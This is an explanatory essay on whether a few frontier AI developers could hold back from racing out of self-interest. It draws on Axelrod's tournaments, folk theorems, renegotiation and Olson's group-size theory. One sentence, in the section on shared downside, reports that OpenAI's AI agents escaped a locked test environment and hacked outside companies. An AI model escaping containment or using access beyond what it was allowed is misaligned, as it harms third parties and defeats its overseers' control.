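# Repeated Interaction and Reputation as Grounds for Cooperation Among a Few AI Developers

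## What is the claim that a few AI developers could restrain themselves?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. They compete hard for customers, researchers and computing power. In 2026 the heads of several of them said that AI may need to advance more slowly, but each company has reason to fear that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Many people conclude that only governments can slow the race.

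Two older bodies of theory suggest another possibility, that a few AI developers in repeated contact may be able to sustain restraint out of self-interest, even where strangers who meet only once could not. Because there are few companies, each can watch the others. They also expect to keep dealing with one another over successive generations of models, so a company that abandons restraint this year has to face its rivals' response next year.

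In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. This is the strictest form of the question, and it is useful because an explanation that relies on good intentions would fail if even one company lacked them. Many people at these companies do care about the harm their products might cause, which should make restraint easier.

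### Who would hold back, and from what

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability yet reached. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four rulers, four fates"), an August 2026 survey from the Chinese trade press, counted four American giants: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has merged with Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their ranking shifts. Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, reported that Musk conceded in July that Anthropic was ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard from late November, rated Anthropic and OpenAI equal on model quality and described the frontier as a race between the two.

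The group has no clear boundary. Meta also builds large models, and Chinese companies publish "open-weight" ones, which anybody can download and run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the Chinese models in July 2026 as closing the gap. The number of players is between two and perhaps half a dozen, depending on how advanced a developer's models must be for it to count. That is small for most industries, but the difference between two and six may matter a good deal to the theory.

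Restraint means choosing, at some sacrifice, to develop AI more slowly or more safely than competition alone would dictate. The sacrifice is part of the definition, so a company that delays a model because it doesn't work yet is not restraining itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the main forms: testing a system's safety during development, studying its likely social effects before release, delaying release until the evidence is good enough, and dropping projects that never meet that standard. All of these use time, staff or computing power that could have gone into a stronger model.

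Two further forms of restraint involve rivals directly: shared testing, and a pause triggered by a bad test result. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, described a pause scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model shows a dangerous capability stops work on it, the other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting a set safety threshold.

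Restraint on speed is called pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can follow. Its opposite, racing, means advancing as fast as possible whatever the shared risk. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper by Askell and colleagues, described cooperation as taking proper precautions while continuing to compete. A company can meet a common safety standard in this way and still try to be first. Pacing requires more restraint, because rivals must also hold back on speed, which is much of what they compete on.

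### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists' standard model of this trap is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made it famous. In the story, police hold two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep silent than if both confess.

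*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gave the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs that most later writers know. The table below applies them to two AI developers, with "restrain" for cooperating and "race" for defecting. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

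If one developer races while its rival holds back, the racer gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the rival gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Each developer gets the reward, R = 3, if both hold back, and the punishment, P = 1, if both race.

Suppose the two meet only once. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by racing. A should therefore race whatever it expects B to do, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained themselves. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

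The same trap arises with any payoffs that satisfy T > R > P > S. Axelrod also required that R exceed the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so the two developers could not do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

The table's cells can be read as outcomes for AI companies. Askell and colleagues pointed out that when both companies race, they finish in much the same positions as if both had been careful, but with riskier systems. The zero stands for a company that stops alone. Felstead reported Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company would mostly change who the front-runner is. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published an open letter calling on every AI lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that no lab could be confident the others would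 follow. That fits the table, but the labs may instead have seen no need for a pause. Whether the AI race has these payoffs is disputed.

In Axelrod's version of the game, the players also cannot make enforceable promises, know the other's move before choosing their own, get rid of the other player, walk away, or change the payoffs. Their only remaining reason to cooperate is the chance that they will meet again. Flood and Dresher's two subjects played the game a hundred times in a row and did not always defect.

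### How the argument came to AI

Most companies take some care over safety because careless ones lose customers, lawsuits or the goodwill of regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argued in their paper that each of these pressures is weaker for AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators struggle to. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough accident could cost more than any company can pay.

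When companies compete, one that cuts safety work to gain speed improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they have not cut safety work in a similar race. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation and liability already penalize drug companies for their failures.

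They called the result a collective action problem: all the companies would be better off cooperating, but each expects to do better by defecting. They then asked what would tip a company towards cooperation. Let p be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's restraint. In the notation of the table, restraint is the better choice when

$$pR + (1-p)S > pT + (1-p)P.$$

Each symbol in that inequality corresponds to one of their five conditions.

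The condition they called high trust means a larger p. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If a rival let outsiders inspect its training runs, Anthropic would be more confident that the rival had slowed down or paused. Shared upside means a larger R. For example, joint research on preventing misuse might give every participant a safeguard that none would have built alone.

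Low exposure means a company loses less by being the only careful one, so S rises. Siegler reported in August 2026 on a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. If every model had to pass such a check, a developer that skipped its own tests could not count on reaching customers sooner, so a careful rival would risk less by running them.

Low advantage means a smaller T, so a company gains less by cheating. Cheaper and faster safety tests would help, since a company would save less by skipping them. Askell and colleagues warned that closely matched front-runners have more to gain from not restraining themselves when a rival does. By Parekh's count, that describes Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026.

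The last condition, shared downside, means a lower P, because the companies expect mutual racing to go badly for all of them. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. An accident like that can damage public trust in every developer, including those not involved.

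With the table's numbers, the inequality becomes 3p > 5p + (1 − p), or 3p > 4p + 1, which no probability satisfies. Trust alone therefore cannot make restraint the better choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. It even makes racing slightly more attractive, because racing earns a developer 1 point more than restraint against a rival sure to race and 2 points more against a rival sure to restrain itself. Trust can support restraint only if the payoffs change. If the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the others stay the same, restraint becomes the better choice for any developer that thinks its rival more likely than not to reciprocate.

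Repeated interaction can give AI developers a reason to cooperate. Askell and colleagues noted that the threat of retaliation lowers the value of betraying a partner, while the promise of reciprocity raises the value of cooperating. They thought their payoff table, which models a single interaction, was if anything too pessimistic, because a real race to the bottom would unfold over many interactions. But they warned that if AI advances very rapidly, development may come to resemble a one-shot game.

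Their paper has no formal model, so the five conditions show the direction of each change's effect but not its size. It also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage; if latecomers do just as well, there is less reason to race. It treats restraint as a yes-or-no choice that rivals can see. Askell and colleagues admitted that real companies restrain themselves to varying degrees, that a company may cut corners without realising it, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept its word.

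By the summer of 2026 the argument had moved from research papers into the news. When more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition on pacing AI development, Axios called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone and asked Washington to support an international framework. That is a natural conclusion if the game is played once, but the claim about a few developers is that repeated contact may put them in a different game.

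### Repetition and small numbers

The phrase "a few developers who meet repeatedly" combines two easily confused ideas, that the developers are few and that they meet repeatedly. The idea about repetition comes from Axelrod, who asked when cooperation will emerge among egoists with no central authority over them. His answer is that they must have a large enough chance of meeting again, and that each player must recognise the other and remember what it did. One of his everyday examples is a firm that keeps its prices high because it expects its single major competitor to do the same. The example is a little awkward for anyone applying the theory to AI safety, because customers pay the higher prices, and Axelrod said plainly that cooperation between players can be bad for everyone else.

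The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups will not voluntarily provide themselves with a collective good, a benefit that reaches every member whether or not that member helped to provide it. A small group might, because one member may get a big enough share of the benefit to find it worth providing the good alone. Even then, Olson expected small groups to provide less of the good than would be best for them.

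Small numbers and a shared future don't always occur together, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Two firms bidding for a single contract are few, but they may never deal with each other again. Thousands of traders who return to the same market every morning have a shared future, but nobody notices what any one of them does. Olson's lone contributor doesn't fit the table above, where a developer that restrains itself alone gets 0 when it could have had 1. A company willing to hold back whatever its rivals do must face different payoffs. Frontier developers appear to have both small numbers and a shared future, which makes the claim plausible enough to test.

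There are three objections to the claim. First, a developer that gains a decisive lead, one so large that its rivals can no longer catch up or retaliate, has no reason to fear punishment in future rounds. Second, a new developer that has promised nothing can enter and take the customers and the lead that the restrained companies gave up. Third, Felstead argued that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on limiting output, may prohibit the agreement that would make a pause hold.

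## How can expected future dealings make restraint pay?

A developer that races while its rival holds back gets 5 points instead of 3. It keeps that gain if the two never meet again, but if they do, the rival can race in later rounds, and the developer may then lose more than the 2 points it gained. Whether this deters the developer depends on how much it cares about later rounds.

The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one point in the next round. With d at 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 today, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. Axelrod wrote that later points count for less because people prefer to have a benefit sooner and because the relationship may end before the next round. Suppose a round lasts a year, and a developer values next year's profits at 95% of this year's but sees a one-in-five chance that the rivalry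 will be over by then. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Axelrod called the influence of expected later rounds on a present choice the "shadow of the future".

### The threshold

The simplest threat is a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose two developers both follow it. As long as neither races, each gets R in every round, which is worth

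$$R + dR + d^2R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-d}.$$

If one of them races now, it gets T once. From the next round on its rival races, and its own best reply is to keep racing, so it gets P in every later round. That is worth

$$T + dP + d^2P + \dots = T + \frac{dP}{1-d}.$$

Restraint pays if

$$\frac{R}{1-d} \ge T + \frac{dP}{1-d}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and solving for d gives

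$$d \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The threshold's numerator is the developer's immediate gain from racing, and its denominator is the drop in the developer's payoff once the rival starts racing too. With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Delaying the betrayal doesn't change the threshold, because a developer that plans to race in round ten will face the same calculation then.

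Axelrod worked through one case above the threshold and one below it. When d is 0.9, steady restraint is worth 30 points and racing is worth 14. When d is 0.3, restraint is worth only 4.3 points and racing 5.4, so a developer that cares this little about the future will race even though it knows its rival will retaliate. No other threat would stop it, because a developer can always secure 1 point a round by racing, which makes an endless race the worst punishment its rival can inflict.

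The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) discusses an old experiment in which people played seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated least, in 26.8% of their choices, when T was 50, R was 1, P was −1 and S was −50. The formula gives a threshold of 49/51, or about 0.96, for those payoffs. If AI developers expect an enormous prize for racing while others hold back, they too would need almost perfect patience for restraint to pay.

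### Rounds and retaliation among developers

For AI developers, a round could be a release or a training run (the months of computation that produce a new model). Rivals can respond quickly to a release because it is public, but the decision to start a larger training run or skip a safety test is private, and they may learn of it only when the model comes out. Until they do, the developer keeps collecting the temptation payoff.

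The length of a round matters because d compares payoffs in one round with payoffs in the next, however far apart the rounds are. For players who value a payoff two years away at half its present worth, d is 0.5, exactly at the threshold, if they meet every two years, and about 0.84 if they meet every six months. Frequent model releases therefore bring retaliation closer, even though they may look like a symptom of racing.

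Expected future dealings encourage restraint only if no single round is too important. Axelrod advised negotiators of arms treaties to break disarmament into many small steps, so that cheating on any one step gains little compared with the value of later cooperation. By the same reasoning, developers should find limits they renew with each training run easier to sustain than one long pause.

Retaliation would mostly mean resuming the race. A developer that discovers a rival's breach could start the large training run it had postponed, release a model early, or move staff from safety testing to building the next model. This takes away the lead the rival hoped to gain. It also leaves the retaliating developer worse off, since its payoff is 1 in a mutual race and 3 under mutual restraint. Both developers, and everyone else, are exposed to more danger.

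In the standard game, the threat to retaliate is still believable because a developer whose rival is already racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. But some developers may hold back because they fear a catastrophe, and such a developer might prefer holding back alone to making the race more dangerous. For a developer with that preference, the payoff from holding back while its rival races (S) is higher than the payoff from racing too (P). Its rivals can then race and count on its continued restraint, so its fear of catastrophe weakens its threat.

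### Axelrod's tournaments

A player using grim trigger never cooperates again after a rival defects, which is a drawback when the rival might return to restraint. To learn how to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma well, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play against one another. Each of the fourteen programs in his first tournament played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The program with the most total points won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

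The simplest entry, tit for tat, won with an average of 504 points a game. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it. Grim trigger came seventh, with 473. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves. The best of the other programs averaged only 401.

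Axelrod sent out an analysis of these results, invited new entries, and received 62 from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists. He kept the length of the games secret, because players who know which round is the last have a reason to defect in it. Anyone could have submitted tit for tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

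Axelrod credited the success of tit for tat to four properties. It is nice, so it starts no needless conflict. It retaliates at once, which discourages the other player from continuing to defect. It forgives after a single punishment, so cooperation can resume. It is also clear, so opponents can work out what it is doing and see that they do better by cooperating with it. Tit for tat can't outscore an opponent in any single game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won because it and almost all of its opponents scored well together. A developer following it would begin with restraint, respond to a rival's racing by racing in the next round, and stop when the rival stopped.

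Later researchers found that tit for tat's victory depended a good deal on the other entrants. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Programs cooperated in 75% of their moves because many entrants had designed theirs to get along with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, tit for tat fell out of the top sixteen. Most of the new leaders were strategies trained by computer, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents.

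The tournament's format also affected which program won. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues replayed the first tournament in two stages, with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. They tried all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit for tat won 11% of these contests, and another nice program, meaning one that never defects first, won 30%. Together, the eight nice programs won 99.7%. The case for not defecting first is therefore much stronger than the case for tit for tat. It is also the more useful lesson for a few well-informed companies, which have few naive opponents to exploit.

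### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for tat works badly when there are accidents. Suppose two developers both follow it, and one breaks a limit by mistake, perhaps because a model turns out more capable than expected. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first returns to restraint. The first then copies the retaliation, and the two continue to take turns racing. Another accident can leave both racing in every round.

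Something similar happened in Axelrod's first tournament, when tit for tat met Joss, a program that played the same way except that it occasionally defected without provocation. Joss did so on the sixth and twenty-fifth moves, after which both programs defected for the rest of the game. Joss scored 241 and tit for tat 236, whereas unbroken cooperation would have given each 600. In the rerun by Knight and colleagues, a 1% chance of error on each move reduced cooperation across the field from 75% to 65%.

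The usual fix is to forgive more. Axelrod suggested returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". AI developers could do this literally, because they can vary how hard they race. If each reply is a tenth weaker than the one before, the seventh is less than half as strong as the original offence. In a game with only two moves, a player can get a similar effect by letting one defection in ten go unpunished. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) lists several other well-known strategies, including win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move if that earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S.

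Forgiveness weakens deterrence because a player that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which each strategy can sustain mutual restraint under the standard payoffs.

| Strategy used by both developers | What follows one accidental defection | Lowest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both race for ever | 0.50 |
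| Tit for tat | They take turns racing until another accident | 0.67 |
| Tit for tat, forgiving one defection in ten | They take turns racing, for nine retaliations on average | 0.74 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both race for one round, then both restrain | 1.00 |

Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation fastest after someone cheats, but it also deters cheating the least. A cheater gains 2 points in one round and loses 2 in the next, so cheating is worthwhile for anyone who values the next round's points even slightly less than this round's.

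Too much patience with cheats also invites exploitation. A program that defected only after its opponent had defected twice in a row would have won Axelrod's first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, and it came twenty-fourth, partly because a rival program called Tester defected against it every other round without being punished. The right amount of forgiveness depends on whether accidents or deliberate cheating is the greater danger, and AI developers don't yet have much experience of either.

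### Why repetition doesn't predict restraint

The result that repetition can sustain cooperation is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published a proof. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) proved an important version. If players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the one-round game can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, because they can threaten to return to the one-round equilibrium forever if anyone deviates. In the prisoner's dilemma, this threat is called grim trigger.

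*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result to any outcome that gives each player more than the worst the others could force on it. Punishments last for a limited number of rounds, after which cooperation resumes. To make players willing to punish, the strategies also threaten to punish anyone who fails to do so. With three or more players, the result needed a further condition, which allows the group to reward those who punish. Applied literally to AI developers, the threat against lenient players would mean racing against a company because it had stayed careful after another company's breach, and it is hard to imagine a company doing that.

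The theorem is awkward because it allows so many equilibria, including unequal ones. Suppose developer A restrains itself in every round and developer B races in every second round. On average, A gets 1.5 points a round and B gets 4. Both do better than the 1 point a round they would get from an endless race, so this arrangement is also an equilibrium if they are patient enough. A may resent it, but racing in protest would leave A worse off.

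Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If every other developer will race whatever happens, a company that restrains itself gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1 and gains no goodwill for later. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible, but not necessarily likely. Developers might race because they care little about the future, or only because each expects the others to race.

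*16.6 Supergames*, a section of an economics textbook, notes that the folk theorem does not predict which equilibrium players will reach. It adds that strategies such as grim trigger generally depend on players knowing one another's options and payoffs. AI companies know roughly what their rivals can do, but much less about how those rivals weigh profit against the risk of disaster.

### Expectations, focal points and talk

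Expectations do much of the choosing. Suppose A thinks that B will either play grim trigger, with probability p, or race in every round, and A is choosing between the same two strategies. With d at 0.9, grim trigger earns A 30 points against a B that also plays it and 9 against a B that always races. Racing in every round earns A 14 and 10. Grim trigger is the better choice if

$$30p + 9(1-p) \ge 14p + 10(1-p),$$

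which holds once p reaches 1/17, or about 6%. In a single round no amount of trust could make restraint the better choice, but with a long enough future a little is sufficient. With d at 0.6, still above the threshold, A would need to think the chances at least even.

Pessimism about other players can also be self-fulfilling. Downing, an entrant in Axelrod's first tournament, was designed to estimate how its opponent responded and then choose the most profitable reply. It initially assumed that the opponent would not respond to cooperation, so it defected on the first two moves, provoked retaliation, and finished tenth. Axelrod calculated that it would have won by a wide margin with a more optimistic initial assumption and no other change.

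Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals do resembles tit for tat without the opening move. A developer playing tit for tat would begin by showing restraint. If every developer instead offers to slow down only after the others have, they can all be sincere and still go on racing, so they need some way to begin together.

It can help to have a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each player to expect the others to choose it even without discussion. A rule such as "stop when a model shows this particular capability" stands out more than a promise to be careful, and a company can more easily tell whether it is complying. But a conspicuous rule can still fail, as the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause did.

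Rivals can also make a rule known through their conduct. Axelrod quoted a British officer of the First World War who took over a quiet stretch of trench from French troops. The French said they fired two shots for every one fired at them but never fired first, and that the Germans understood this well. AI developers can make their rules known more easily by publishing them, although antitrust law may limit what they can arrange with one another.

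*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) examines a less obvious drawback of talking. If players can talk their way into a good equilibrium before the game, they can also talk after somebody cheats. Both would then gain by forgetting the offence and going back to 3 points each, instead of punishing it with a race worth 1 point each. A developer that foresees this conversation has little reason to fear the punishment. The ability to negotiate that helps companies begin a pause could therefore also weaken the deterrent against breaking it.

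Farrell and Maskin showed that cooperation can survive if the punishment doesn't hurt the player who imposes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheater can do penance by cooperating for a time while the injured player defects. If the penance lasts one round, the injured player gets 5 and the cheater 0, and then both return to 3. The injured player gains from the penalty and so has no reason to waive it, and the cheater accepts it because refusing would restart it. Under the standard payoffs, one round of penance deters cheating if d is at least two-thirds.

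An AI developer that broke a pause might do penance by keeping its next model off the market while its rivals released theirs. The rivals could then gain customers from the offender without cutting their own safety work. This avoids much of the danger of retaliating by racing, but it requires a company that has just broken one commitment to keep another.

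## Why might a small group succeed where a large one fails?

The threats described so far involve two developers, but there may be half a dozen at the frontier. Olson's theory gives a reason their number would matter even if they never expected to deal with each other again. It starts from what one member gains by acting for the whole group.

### One member's share and the whole cost

A collective good reaches every member of a group, so each member would rather the others paid for it. Let V be the good's total value to the group, F the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C the full cost. Olson's point was that the member gains by paying the whole cost alone if

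$$FV > C, \quad \text{or} \quad F > \frac{C}{V}.$$

One of his examples is a group of property owners lobbying for a tax cut. Suppose the cut would save the owners of a street $100,000 in total, and the campaign to win it would cost $20,000. Anyone who owns more than a fifth of the street would gain by paying for the campaign alone.

If four people own equal parts of the street, each would save $25,000, and any of them would rather pay the whole bill than go without the tax cut. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. Such a group will probably get the good, perhaps without any organisation. It can still fail if each member holds back, hoping another will pay.

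With ten equal owners, each saves only $10,000, so nobody will pay alone. They could split the bill at $2,000 each. If one of them then stopped paying, the other nine would owe $2,222 each. They would notice, and they might stop paying too. The first owner would then have given up $10,000 to save $2,000. That risk is a reason to keep paying, but an owner might gamble that the others will continue. Olson called this an intermediate group, in which no member will pay alone but members notice whether others contribute. He thought such a group might or might not succeed, and that success required at least tacit coordination.

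With a thousand equal owners, each saves $100 and owes $20. If one stops paying, each of the others owes about two cents more. Nobody reacts, so each owner does better by not paying, and there is no campaign. Olson called this a latent group. It needs selective incentives to act, his term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a particular member contributes. Large groups are also harder to organise.

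The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume, who drew this contrast in the eighteenth century, long before Olson. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people could never manage it. Frontier developers are much closer to the two neighbours. Each is large enough for the others to notice what it does, so they are a privileged or an intermediate group, depending on what they want and what it costs.

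### Why the largest member pays

Now suppose one of the ten owners has 40% of the street, another has 20%, and the other eight have 5% each. The group is privileged again, because a $20,000 campaign would save the largest owner $40,000. Olson therefore expected unequal groups to provide collective goods for themselves more readily than equal groups of the same size.

Small groups still provide too little. Suppose the campaign has four stages, each costing $5,000, and the stages add tax savings of $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The largest owner receives 40% of those savings, or $16,000, $12,000, $8,000 and $4,000. That owner pays for three stages and stops, because the fourth would cost $5,000 and save the owner only $4,000, although it would save the group $10,000.

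The second-largest owner, acting alone, would have bought the first two stages. But the largest owner will buy three anyway, so the second pays nothing and saves $18,000. The largest owner has twice as much property but ends up only $21,000 better off. Olson called this a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he intended no moral judgement. He thought it could help explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

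The largest owner could threaten to pay for less, but the others know that carrying out the threat would hurt the largest owner most. Fear of a catastrophe weakens an AI developer's threats in the same way, so the most worried developer may end up doing most of the work to prevent one.

### Groups that fear outsiders

The property owners would welcome help from the next street, because a tax cut there takes nothing from them. Olson called such a group inclusive. But firms trying to keep the price of their product high can sell only so much at that price, so whatever one firm sells, another cannot. Each would like fewer rivals, and Olson called their group exclusive.

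Whether a group is exclusive or inclusive depends on what it wants, so the same companies can form both kinds. Firms are an exclusive group when they restrict output and an inclusive one when they lobby for lower taxes. AI developers are an inclusive group when they publish safety research or lobby for government testing. They are closer to an exclusive group when they slow down, because the customers they give up can go to a rival.

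An exclusive group usually needs everyone to take part. If most firms restrict output to raise the price, one that stays out can expand its sales at the new price until the others have no sales left. Olson made an exception for an outsider whose costs rise steeply as it expands. A shortage of computing power might have this effect in AI, since a small developer that ignored a pause could not immediately serve all the other developers' customers.

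The need for full participation gives every member bargaining power. Suppose five developers would each gain 10 points from a pause that works only if all of them join. Without the fifth, the other four lose 40 points between them, so they would give it almost that much to take part. But each of the five can make the same demand, and their demands may add up to more than the 50 points the pause is worth. Olson compared this to a voting rule that requires unanimity. An inclusive group rarely has this problem, because it can usually go ahead without a member that refuses.

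### Numbers in a repeated game

Repetition gives numbers a separate importance. In a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, analysed how rival firms can keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose N equal firms share a total profit of π in each round, so each gets π/N. One of them can undercut the rest slightly and take all of π for one round. A price war then reduces everyone's profit to zero for good. Cooperation pays if

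$$\frac{\pi/N}{1-d} \ge \pi, \quad \text{or} \quad d \ge 1-\frac{1}{N}.$$

This is the earlier threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), with T = π, R = π/N and P = 0. If the discount factor reflects only the interest rate, the interest rate per round must be at most 1/(N − 1).

| Number of firms (N) | Each firm's share of the profit | Lowest d that sustains cooperation | Highest interest rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
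| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 11% |

Cheating is more tempting in a larger group because a developer that cheats takes profit from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of future profits. The developer in the earlier example, whose discount factor was 0.76, would cooperate in a group of four but not in a group of five.

The formula assumes that the firms sell identical products, have the same costs and are equally patient. It also assumes that all customers switch at once to the cheapest firm, which can serve them all, and that rivals see the price cut and respond in the next round. Finally, it assumes that demand is steady and that nobody enters the market.

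Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI. If one of five developers could seize only half of the total profit in a round, the threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. If it could seize all of the profit, but developers still earned half their normal profit while racing, the threshold would rise to 0.89. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the figures in the table.

Unequal size also makes cooperation harder in the repeated game, because the smaller member has little to lose, whereas in Olson's theory it helps by producing a member willing to fund the shared good. Ivaldi and colleagues showed that in a market split between two firms, the smaller one cooperates only if its discount factor d is at least 1 − s, where s is its market share. A firm with 20% of the market therefore needs a discount factor of 0.8, the same as one of five equal firms. The largest AI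 developer may thus be the most likely to fund work that benefits everyone, and the smallest the most likely to break a pause.

But that doesn't make the leader trustworthy. Firms often have unequal shares because one has lower costs or a better product, and Ivaldi and colleagues found that such a firm is hard to discipline. It gains more from each customer it takes and has less to fear from a price war with weaker rivals.

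A larger group may also find it harder to settle on a common rule, since fewer options will seem obvious to everyone. Ivaldi and colleagues considered this intuitive but noted that economists had done little work on it.

### Does size itself matter?

The street example supported Olson's conclusion partly because the total saving was fixed at $100,000, so each owner's share shrank as the group grew. If a thousand owners could each save $25,000 from the same $20,000 campaign, any one of them would gain by paying for it alone.

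Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that size hurts a group only when the cost of the good rises with the number of people who enjoy it. Suppose a university department shares its computer terminals, and half its members want to work at any one time. A department of ten needs five terminals, and a department of a hundred needs fifty. Someone who buys one terminal for $500 improves their own access by a tenth in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one. To justify the purchase, they would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one.

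Some goods cost the same however many people use them. Oliver and Marwell's example is connecting a computer centre to an international network, for a fee that one user must pay in full. If one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay, a centre with ten users has about a 10% chance of being connected. A centre with a hundred users has about a 60% chance, and one with a thousand is almost certain to be connected. For such goods, a larger group does better because it is more likely to include someone unusually rich or interested.

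Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. When other people provide part of a good, a member saves money and may spend some of it on more of the same good. Members then cut their own contributions by less than the others add, so the total rises as the group grows. Chamberlin found that this happens with inclusive goods, but that the supply of exclusive goods falls as the group grows.

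According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of graduate students' notes, Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that the important number is k, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain by paying for the good without help. In the street example, k is 1 with four equal owners, 3 with ten and 201 with a thousand. If one of ten owners has 40% of the street, k is 1. A small group often, but not necessarily, has a small k.

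Olson had anticipated part of this criticism. He accepted in a footnote that one person might provide a cheap good for millions, but considered such cases trivial because the amount would be tiny compared with what the group needed. Even so, the critics weaken any general claim that having few members makes a group cooperate. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* also reports experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided a public good.

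Small groups still have one clear advantage, which is that they can punish defectors more easily. Hardin observed in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if one side of a two-person exchange tries to get something for nothing, the other can refuse to go ahead. When a subgroup provides a good that everyone enjoys, its members cannot withhold it from free riders without losing it themselves. Six developers have a milder version of this problem, because if five retaliate against the sixth by racing, they also end their restraint toward one another.

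Penance would avoid this but needs the offender's cooperation, whereas a punishment aimed only at the offender does not. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a European court case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly against one rival. AI developers might cut their prices for the offender's main customers, or exclude it from joint research, while keeping their own limits on training.

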